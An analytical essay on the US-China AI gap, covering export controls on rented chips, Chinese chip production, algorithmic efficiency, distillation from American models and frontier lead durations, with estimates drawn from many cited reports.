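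Renting became the largest foreign source because the chips never have to enter China. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia* reports that the Institute for Progress expected rented compute to grow from a quarter of China's supply at the end of 2026 to a third a year later. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered its estimate of the share from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November.

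These shares understate how much rented chips matter for the best models. A flagship training run needs thousands of chips working together, and rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute that Chinese companies can use for such runs, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, or roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

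### The American rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, released a rule against this kind of rental, which took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, 2026). This unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s.

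A data centre's operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites or by renting through a middleman. It also can't wait until the chips arrive and then find Chinese customers, because the change of use needs its own authorisation. If the operator won't say who its customers are, the supplier has to resolve the matter before shipping. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA.

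The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a high risk of smuggling. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule also makes it harder for foreign chip factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence.

The rule's effect depends on how strictly officials apply it. They will decide applications case by case, and the rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video in an app. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Malaysia's main data-centre region, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance, which might claim much of its use under that exemption. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the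 United States. There is some reason to doubt that the department will apply the rule strictly. In 2024 it opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, but more than two years later it had not put the company on its trade blacklist.

Companies nevertheless reacted within weeks. A source told Reuters that the rule could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down, and that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asia, which suggests that some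 Chinese customers had already left or that data centres were turning them away. The rule is new and officials have not yet decided many licence applications, so the lasting effect could be larger or smaller.

According to a rough estimate from ChinaTalk's model, by the end of 2028 Chinese companies would reach a given amount of frontier compute a little more than a month later for every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule stops. The rule would therefore have to stop somewhat more than half of that rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

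A six-month delay in compute does not delay models by six months, as ChinaTalk itself points out. If Chinese compute nearly doubles each year, a six-month delay leaves developers with about 28% less than they would have had. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that shortfall sets them back less than two months. The calculation assumes that researchers keep improving their methods at the same pace with less compute for experiments. It also averages over companies, and a laboratory that loses the only cluster large enough to train its next model could be delayed by a year.

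Some Chinese companies may find other suppliers. An analyst quoted by Hindustan Times thinks middlemen could lease compute in Japan or Kazakhstan. Beijing could also relieve the shortage by allowing imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington has approved for sale. A large number of H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. But Beijing has in effect blocked these imports to push companies towards domestic chips, accepting a worse shortage now in the hope of reducing it later.

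### Chips made in China

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but a buyer could in principle get the same computing performance for the same money by linking more of them. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price. However, Western chips also moved data between memory and processor faster, which matters when a model handles long texts.

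The gap has since grown. David Feith, who argued for tighter controls in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei says its Ascend 960DT training chip will be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

Weak chips would be a smaller problem if China could make enough of them. SMIC, the state-backed factory that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy the lithography machines that print the finest circuits in a single exposure. Its older machines have to expose the same layer several times, which takes longer and creates more chances for defects. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at the "7-nanometre" generation, which the leading manufacturers first reached in 2018.

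Defects matter a great deal because AI processors are large. In a simple model, the share of working chips, or yield, is

e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. For a processor of 6 square centimetres, 0.1 defects per square centimetre give a yield of 55%, and 0.3 give 17%. A factory that cut its defects from the second level to the first would triple its output without buying any new machines.

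SMIC's capacity for processors may still be enough. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* assumes lower yields at SMIC than at TSMC, its Taiwanese rival, and calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its capacity for them. That is far more than Huawei is expected to sell as finished chips. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its top chips in 2025, according to City Journal's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China*.

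High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, explains much of the difference. Epoch AI considers it the main obstacle to higher production. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun making a generation of this memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of that output is usable. About 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use Chinese memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Because a finished chip needs both a processor and fast memory, making more processors would hardly increase China's supply of AI chips in the short run. The supply could grow quickly if CXMT solved its manufacturing problems.

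The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants the controls to stay, made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, Huawei's total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Since Huawei's output would rise fivefold over those two years, Nvidia's would have to rise roughly twelvefold. Huawei would do better relative to Nvidia if a shortage of power or factory capacity held Nvidia back.

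Forecasts of China's market make its industry look much stronger. The bank UBS forecasts that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts almost the same share of the high-end market already in 2026. The two firms may count different chips, but neither figure shows that the shortage is ending. For example, if China makes 40 chips and imports 60, then stops importing, the domestic share rises from 40% to 100% but the supply of new chips falls by 60%.

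The Institute for Progress counts all the compute Chinese companies can use, including rented, smuggled and older chips. On that measure, American designs would still have provided about 65% of the total in 2027. This is consistent with AI Futures Project's view that China won't make AI chips in significant numbers before the 2030s.

A large model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be better evidence than any market share figure. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as the main platform for training its V5 model in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, so they would have to rewrite a lot of code even if Huawei chips were plentiful.

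### What electricity can offset

China is short of chips but has plenty of spare electricity. City Journal reports that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year. An H100 with its server and cooling draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s needs about 6.4 gigawatts. If Chinese chips used three times as much power for the same work, the total would be 19 gigawatts, less than a twentieth of that year's additions. Much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which produce power only part of the time, but it would still supply much more than 19 gigawatts on average.

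A surplus of electricity lets Chinese developers link many weak processors and keep running old equipment that an American company would have replaced to free up electricity. But as Qian argues, the surplus can't replace missing chips.

A shortage in the United States could help China indirectly. American developers could then buy more chips than they could plug in, and their advantage in working compute would stop growing. That had not happened by late 2026. ChinaTalk cites an expected 56 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity by the end of the year, compared with a forecast that large Chinese companies would have been leasing nearly 4 gigawatts overseas by 2029 without the new rule.

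### Better methods

Better methods let a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The standard estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is that the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. This estimate covers pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Estimates based on broader measures of capability are about 6 a year.

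The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a much faster rate for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached or exceeded that level with less training compute than any earlier model had. The median line shows the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment gives a factor of 60. The author forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

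MIRI's figures include improvements in the later stages of training, and they describe catch-up progress, which means reaching a level someone else has already reached. A follower can save compute by learning from the leader's published work or by distillation, options the leader did not have. Developers may also have tuned some low-compute models to well-known tests. The compute needed to extend the frontier probably falls more slowly than the compute needed to catch up.

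Catch-up progress is still the right rate for estimating a follower's delay. If the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor of c a year, and the follower's own compute grows by a factor of h, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

log R / log (c × h)

years. The table uses a shortage of 16 to 1 and the growth that the Institute for Progress expected for China, a factor of 1.9 a year.

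| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Follower's delay |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 19 months |
| 6 times | 14 months |
| 20 times | 9 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The last figure matches the average Chinese lag that Epoch AI measured, but this only weakly supports the 60-fold estimate. MIRI's data probably include some of the Chinese models whose lag the estimate would explain, and the 16-to-1 ratio may be wrong.

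A more efficient training method can shorten the follower's delay without reducing the leader's relative advantage in compute. Suppose the leader has 160 units of compute and the follower has 10, and someone publishes a method that makes every unit three times as productive. They now have the equivalent of 480 and 30, and the ratio is still 16 to 1. The follower can train a model that used to need 30 units, and the leader can train one that would have needed 480. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect. They conclude that the developers with the most compute will tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread to everyone else.

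A better method narrows the ratio only if the follower benefits more than the leader. If the follower in the example kept the method secret, its 16-to-1 shortage would shrink to about 5 to 1, and with effective compute growing tenfold a year, its delay would fall from 14 months to 9. The advantage would disappear once the leader worked out the method, and Chinese developers who publish their research make that easy. The follower could also benefit more from a method suited to small or weak clusters, such as a way of training across chips with slow connections. American developers would gain little from it because their connections are already fast.

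The ratio also matters less if extra compute stops helping. If a model that checks invoices is already almost perfect, a leader with 16 times the follower's compute can barely improve it, and the follower soon catches up. This may be why Chinese models do so well on everyday tasks. The effect helps a follower little at the frontier, where more compute still brings better results.

### The shortage of money

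Chinese developers would have less compute than American ones even without export controls, because they have less money to buy it. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. The gap is narrower for the largest companies. *United States vs China* (Heffernan 2026), an investor's blog post, cites Goldman Sachs projections that five large American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and four Chinese ones about $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. Public reports cited by AI Futures Project suggest a ratio of about 4 to 1 for spending on AI chips in 2025.

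The Goldman Sachs ratio allows a rough division of the delay between the controls and a shortage of money. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a 16 to 1 shortage of compute means a delay of 14 months. If China could buy any chip at the American price, and its compute were then proportional to its investment, the shortage would be 7.5 to 1 and the delay 10 to 11 months. Removing the controls would therefore shorten the delay by about four months. The two ratios measure different things, so the true division could be quite different, but a shortage of money could easily account for more of the delay than the controls do.

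Spending would rise if the controls ended, however. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance earn large profits from other businesses, and their investment is low partly because they can't get the chips they want. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Southeast Asia, about as much compute as Chinese companies were renting abroad in total. The American government returned the applications without a decision. State money is also available. City Journal reports that the Bank of China pledged 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI computing centres for companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and Alibaba.

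Start-ups such as Moonshot and Zhipu depend on new releases to raise funds, so a shortage of compute can leave them short of money. Ivan Su of the financial services firm Morningstar told Hindustan Times that stalling is "an existential risk" for such companies. Some of their engineers might then move to Alibaba or ByteDance, where they would have more chips to use, or leave the country, as one investor in Shanghai fears.

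## How much a follower gains from the leader's work

A follower can read the leader's research, hire its staff, rebuild what it has shown to be possible, steal its secrets, or train on its models' answers. In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether any of this could make up for having only a tenth of the leader's compute. It described three approaches: inventing better methods faster than the leader, replicating the leader's methods, and using the leader's models. Only the first can take a follower past the leader, but the other two can bring it close enough to have a chance of overtaking later.

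Epoch AI judged each approach by one test: whether it helps the follower more than the leader.

### Research, staff and secrets

Published research does little to help a follower catch up, because everyone can read it. DeepSeek has published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, which reduces the compute needed to train models by trial and error. American developers can use both. Some methods help large developers more than small ones. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, saves more compute in larger training runs.

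Epoch AI thinks well-equipped laboratories probably innovate faster than those short of compute, because AI developers use most of their compute for experiments and a laboratory with less can run fewer of them. The Transformer, reasoning models and scaling laws (which predict how much a model improves with more compute) all came from Google or OpenAI. A shortage might still push a follower to invent. Epoch AI accepts that a small laboratory has more reason to try a risky method that could save a lot of compute, since a large laboratory loses much more if the method fails at full scale.

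Staff who change jobs take knowledge with them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a valuable secret about how to train a model may fit in a single sentence. She said that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one employer or country to another. But people move in both directions, and pay draws them towards the leader. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Hiring probably helps the American laboratories more overall, though one engineer who knows which ideas failed could save a Chinese laboratory months of experiments.

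Theft favours the follower, since the leader has more worth stealing. Toner gave three examples. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about its methods. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model, which would be the most valuable thing to steal. A follower that stole them would have the leader's model without the research or the training cost, and its lag would immediately fall almost to zero. The lag would then start to grow again, because the follower would need more than the stolen model to build the next one.

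### Rebuilding what someone else has shown to be possible

Just knowing that something works helps a follower, as it helped the Soviet bomb programme after Hiroshima. Epoch AI gives two examples from AI. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. And after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories released their own within months, in some cases using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train its reasoning model, R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

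Even so, Epoch AI doubts that rebuilding the leader's work can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower that understood a new method on the day the leader released it would still need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader continued to advance. It would usually also need experiments to find out what works. Even with copying, MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

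Waiting makes some inputs cheaper. ChinaTalk points out that leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and for reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. Months later, suppliers often sell the same products more widely and for much less. A follower that waits can get the same training for less and spend the savings elsewhere. This saving passes Epoch AI's test, because only the developer that waits gets the discount.

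### What a model can learn from a stronger one's answers

Distillation is one-sided for a different reason: the leader has no stronger model to learn from. The follower sends many prompts to a strong model (the teacher), records the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes four uses of the teacher. It can write new training examples, supply step-by-step reasoning for the student to imitate, remove errors from existing data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is especially useful for hard tasks, such as converting a large piece of software into another programming language, where it takes a capable model to judge whether the result still works properly.

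The amount of compute a follower could save has grown as developers have used more of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the successful ones. American companies now use more than half of their compute for techniques of this kind, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

DeepSeek published results from distilling R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

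| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the largest student was much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total. It scored within three points of R1 on MATH but more than nine points below it on GPQA. The smallest student did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

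How much compute distillation saves depends on what one measures. Epoch AI found that a distilled model needed several times less pre-training compute than an ordinary one to reach the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach the same MATH score. Evidence on broader ability is thin. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers also made other improvements, so distillation can explain at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from larger ones, come close to the originals in users' votes but often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI tentatively judges that distillation makes a developer's compute go several times further, but probably not ten times.

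A follower also has to do a good deal of its own training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a sceptic, accepts that answers from frontier models are excellent for starting to teach a model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. Epoch AI likewise expects followers to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calls the benefits "very jagged". A laboratory with no training programme for some skill can improve enormously by copying a model that has it. Elsewhere, Lambert says, most distillation is routine work, such as tidying up existing data with a model.

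### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI told a US House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in breach of its terms. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, which focused on multi-step software tasks. By September Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies over five months, most of which it attributed to Alibaba.

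NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) went further, naming six companies and describing distillation as the "core" of their development strategy. The agencies also said DeepSeek had used distillation to train R1. If so, R1 is a weaker example of rebuilding than it seems, since DeepSeek would have had the outputs of American models to learn from, as well as the knowledge that a reasoning model was possible.

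Lambert estimates that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says each company's share exceeded the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used for R1 "by orders of magnitude." An equal split would give each company 50 billion to 130 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many. That is still a lot of data, but the number of tokens doesn't show how much a model improved. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial," but Anthropic could not measure them precisely.

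The Chinese government rejects the accusations and has promised countermeasures if America uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories also deny that distillation explains their progress.

CNAS infers that distillation is valuable because capable Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to put so much effort into it otherwise. The think tank also quotes Chinese researchers who talk about reliance on shortcuts, and notes that China has few specialised suppliers of expert training data, which suggests that its developers get such data elsewhere. This is good evidence that distillation is worth the expense, but API access (paying to send a model requests from one's own software) is cheap compared with a frontier training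 run, so even a modest improvement could justify it.

Measuring directly how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS says that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. Chinese models do better on science and coding than on abstract puzzles, but that doesn't show how much distillation helped. Science and coding may be easier to distil, or Chinese developers may be putting their limited compute into skills that customers will pay for.

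Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) accuses the Americans of double standards. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained early models on the answers of OpenAI's GPT models without anyone calling it theft. The paper's more recent example is Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This is a poor parallel because Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had given away. Tom's Hardware provides a closer one. The American start-up Thinking Machines reportedly used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

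On technical grounds, Fudan argues that no one can copy a model's architecture or efficiency by collecting its answers, and that Chinese developers have invented a great deal in both areas. This is true, but most of the inventions it lists make models cheaper to train or run, and a laboratory can lead in efficiency while still depending on American models for new skills. Toner takes a position between the two sides. She thinks distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers follow so closely.

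### Estimating the lag without distillation

The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation removes 6.5 months of the 13-month lead it would expect from a 16-to-1 advantage in compute. As ChinaTalk describes the method, the institute bases the 13-month figure on how capability has grown with compute in the past, and estimates the effect of distillation from the few available experiments, such as DeepSeek's with R1. The remaining lag of 6.5 months is close to what others have observed.

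80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The arithmetic is consistent, because a fourfold gain would reduce a ratio of 16 to 1 to 4 to 1, which halves the lag under the delay formula used earlier. Fourfold also fits Epoch AI's "several-fold", but the two estimates are not independent because both draw on the R1 experiments.

Those experiments are weak evidence about frontier models. DeepSeek used its own model to train much weaker ones, whereas a leading Chinese laboratory's model is already close to its teacher in capability and may gain less. But the weaker models were trained on about 800,000 examples, far fewer than Anthropic says Chinese companies collected in 2026, so the institute's estimate could be too high or too low.

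The estimate also depends on the two figures in the subtraction. The next table shows how many missing months of the predicted lead need explaining for other plausible values of those figures. It assumes that effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as the institute's figures imply.

| American advantage in compute | Predicted lead | Missing if the true lag is 5 months | If it is 7 months | If it is 9 months |
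|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 1 | 10 months | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 25 to 1 | 15 months | 10 | 8 | 6 |

The American advantage may be smaller than 16 to 1 for any one model, since American companies spread their chips over many projects and customers. The lag may also be longer than public tests suggest. Hindustan Times reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models to be four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. If the lag were nine months and the advantage 8 to 1, almost nothing would be left for distillation to explain.

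Distillation need not explain the whole difference, since rebuilt methods, cheaper data, returning staff and theft could all contribute. ChinaTalk calls all of these "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them. Chinese developers' own ingenuity could also explain part of the difference, though ChinaTalk doubts this because American laboratories can run more experiments and can use what the Chinese publish. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models. A saving of several months is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is six months rather than three.

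### If the leader slows down

A follower that gets part of its speed from the leader will slow down when the leader does. In a December 2026 analysis, ChinaTalk therefore disagrees with Amodei's view that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead. It concludes that America could slow down more than many people think and still keep its lead, perhaps without an agreement with China.

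By the institute's figures, if American laboratories stopped completely, Chinese developers would start 6.5 months behind and could get close to the American level in about that time by continuing to distil American models. But they would then have almost nothing left to learn from those models. With only their own compute, they would reach the American level 13 months after the stop, and then pass it. America could therefore stop for about twice as long as its observed lead before losing first place, though most of the lead would be gone halfway through.

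This calculation probably overstates the leader's advantage somewhat. It assumes that distilled data gives a developer no head start on its next model, but CNAS argues that the gains build on one another, because a better model can produce better training data for its successor. It also attributes all of the missing six and a half months to borrowing from the leader. If half of them reflect Chinese ingenuity, the safe period shrinks from 13 months to about ten.

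One of two milder policies ChinaTalk considers would restrict what laboratories can use, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects America would lose a good part of its lead under this policy, but probably not all of it, because each further advance takes several times more compute than the last. Giving up half of all American compute would set America back only about three months. A limit on growth would be more dangerous than a single cut. If American compute stayed constant while China's grew 1.9-fold a year, a 16-to-1 American advantage would disappear in a little over four years.

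Under the other policy, laboratories would keep developing at full speed but delay each new model's release for more safety testing. ChinaTalk supposes that drafting is worth about six months to China. If American laboratories held their models for six extra months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change.

The institute estimates that losing distillation altogether would set the Chinese back about 6.5 months, so six months is close to the longest setback that such a delay could cause. The table shows what happens if the setback is shorter. It includes ChinaTalk's two-month allowance for unreleased American models, which makes today's true lag nine months.

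| Extra delay to Chinese models | Lag behind released American models | Lag behind the models American laboratories have |
|---|---|---|
| Today, with no holding back | 7 months | 9 months |
| None | 1 month | 9 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 7 months | 15 months |

Holding models back therefore doesn't shrink the true American lead, even if Chinese developers learn nothing from American models. But it could make China look almost level, and customers can buy only what companies release, so American laboratories would lose income they could have spent on chips. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose revenue but doubts that Chinese laboratories would gain all of it. Keeping a model private also doesn't stop leaks through theft or departing staff.

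Chinese developers might also respond to a slower leader by becoming more original. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. One Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to get ahead. Another report gave a different reason, fear of the White House. In 2024, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek worried that China would remain a follower if it did not learn to originate. Fudan expects that restrictions on distillation will raise Chinese costs in the short run but speed up basic innovation later.

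But originality requires choosing a direction as well as working hard, and Chinese laboratories have often taken their direction from America. A source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. If American laboratories stopped showing what was possible, Chinese ones would have to make expensive guesses more often, and with fewer chips. ChinaTalk's argument is therefore more convincing for a slowdown lasting months than for one lasting several years, because the longer slowdown would give Chinese developers time to change how they work.

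### What tighter defences have shown so far

American laboratories have been trying to stop distillation without slowing their own work. Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 that new safeguards had reduced the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The safeguards mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which Anthropic considers the most valuable material for training a student model. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that simulated attackers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Each company tested its own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to get around some of its safeguards. The safeguards have also cost Anthropic perhaps 5 to 7% of its revenue.

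Even a 99% reduction might leave a useful amount of text. If the 180 million messages that Anthropic counted were as long as Lambert assumed the earlier ones were, they contained roughly 1.7 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 17 billion to 45 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. The comparison is loose, because matching a frontier model of late 2026 probably takes far more tokens and Anthropic's percentage refers specifically to reasoning. ChinaTalk adds that hiding the reasoning protects some skills better than others. A customer who uses a model to write software still sees the code and each action the model takes, and can run the code to check it. Coding is also the skill for which Chinese developers seem to have drawn most on the leader's work.

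The effect on Chinese models isn't visible yet. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with the loss of American models' reasoning, but the nine-month lag it mentions is a projection. The measured lag of six to seven months for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is weak evidence of how well the new defences work, since Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude while developing that model. Developers can also keep using data they collected before October. A training run takes about three months, so the first flagship models built without much fresh American data may not appear until well into 2027. By then, the November rule on rented chips will have begun to delay releases too.

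ByteDance may be a cleaner comparison, because it had stopped distilling other companies' models by August and is believed to hold a large stock of Nvidia chips. If its models keep pace with the best American models while those of Moonshot and Zhipu fall behind, chips probably matter more than distillation. If ByteDance falls behind too, distillation probably helped a good deal.

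## AI companies that started late or fell behind

American and European AI companies are allowed to buy any chips they can afford and hire anyone willing to join them, so when one lacks an input, government restrictions are not the cause. Their records therefore help separate the effects of a shortage from the effects of export controls.

### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Leads have been much shorter since then. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

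The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or that competition may have become fiercer. Faster progress also makes records fall more often, even if one company sets them all. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

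OpenAI set many of them. Epoch AI's September scores, which differ slightly from those behind its July count, also show 17 changes of leader up to June 2026. In nine, the lead passed from one company to another, and in the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. From February 2024 to June 2026, OpenAI led about 80% of the time, Anthropic 15% and Google 5%. No other company led between GPT-4's release and mid-August 2026. The median of seven weeks therefore makes the top position look more contested than it was.

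Some of the changes are also too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the 90% range for GPT-4's score is nine points wide. Anthropic's Fable 5 leads OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in the September scores, but GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points in July.

Other companies have tried to join the leaders, with varying success. The table uses the September scores and measures lags the same way as the earlier table of Moonshot's models.

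| Company | Model | Released | ECI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 3 | April 2025 | 139.1 | 4 months |
| | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 3 months |
| | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.5 | 4 months |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 4 months |
| | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | None |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 1 month |
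| | Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 7 months |
| | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 5 months |
| | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6 months |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 3 months |
| | Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | 8 months |
| | Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 16 months |

### xAI and Anthropic

xAI had no model and no chips when Elon Musk founded it in 2023, around the time OpenAI released GPT-4. It hired researchers from established laboratories, who brought much of the know-how it needed. In 2024 it raised about $12 billion and built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, where it had the first 100,000 Nvidia chips running in about four months. By July 2025 its Grok 4 model was only three months behind the frontier.

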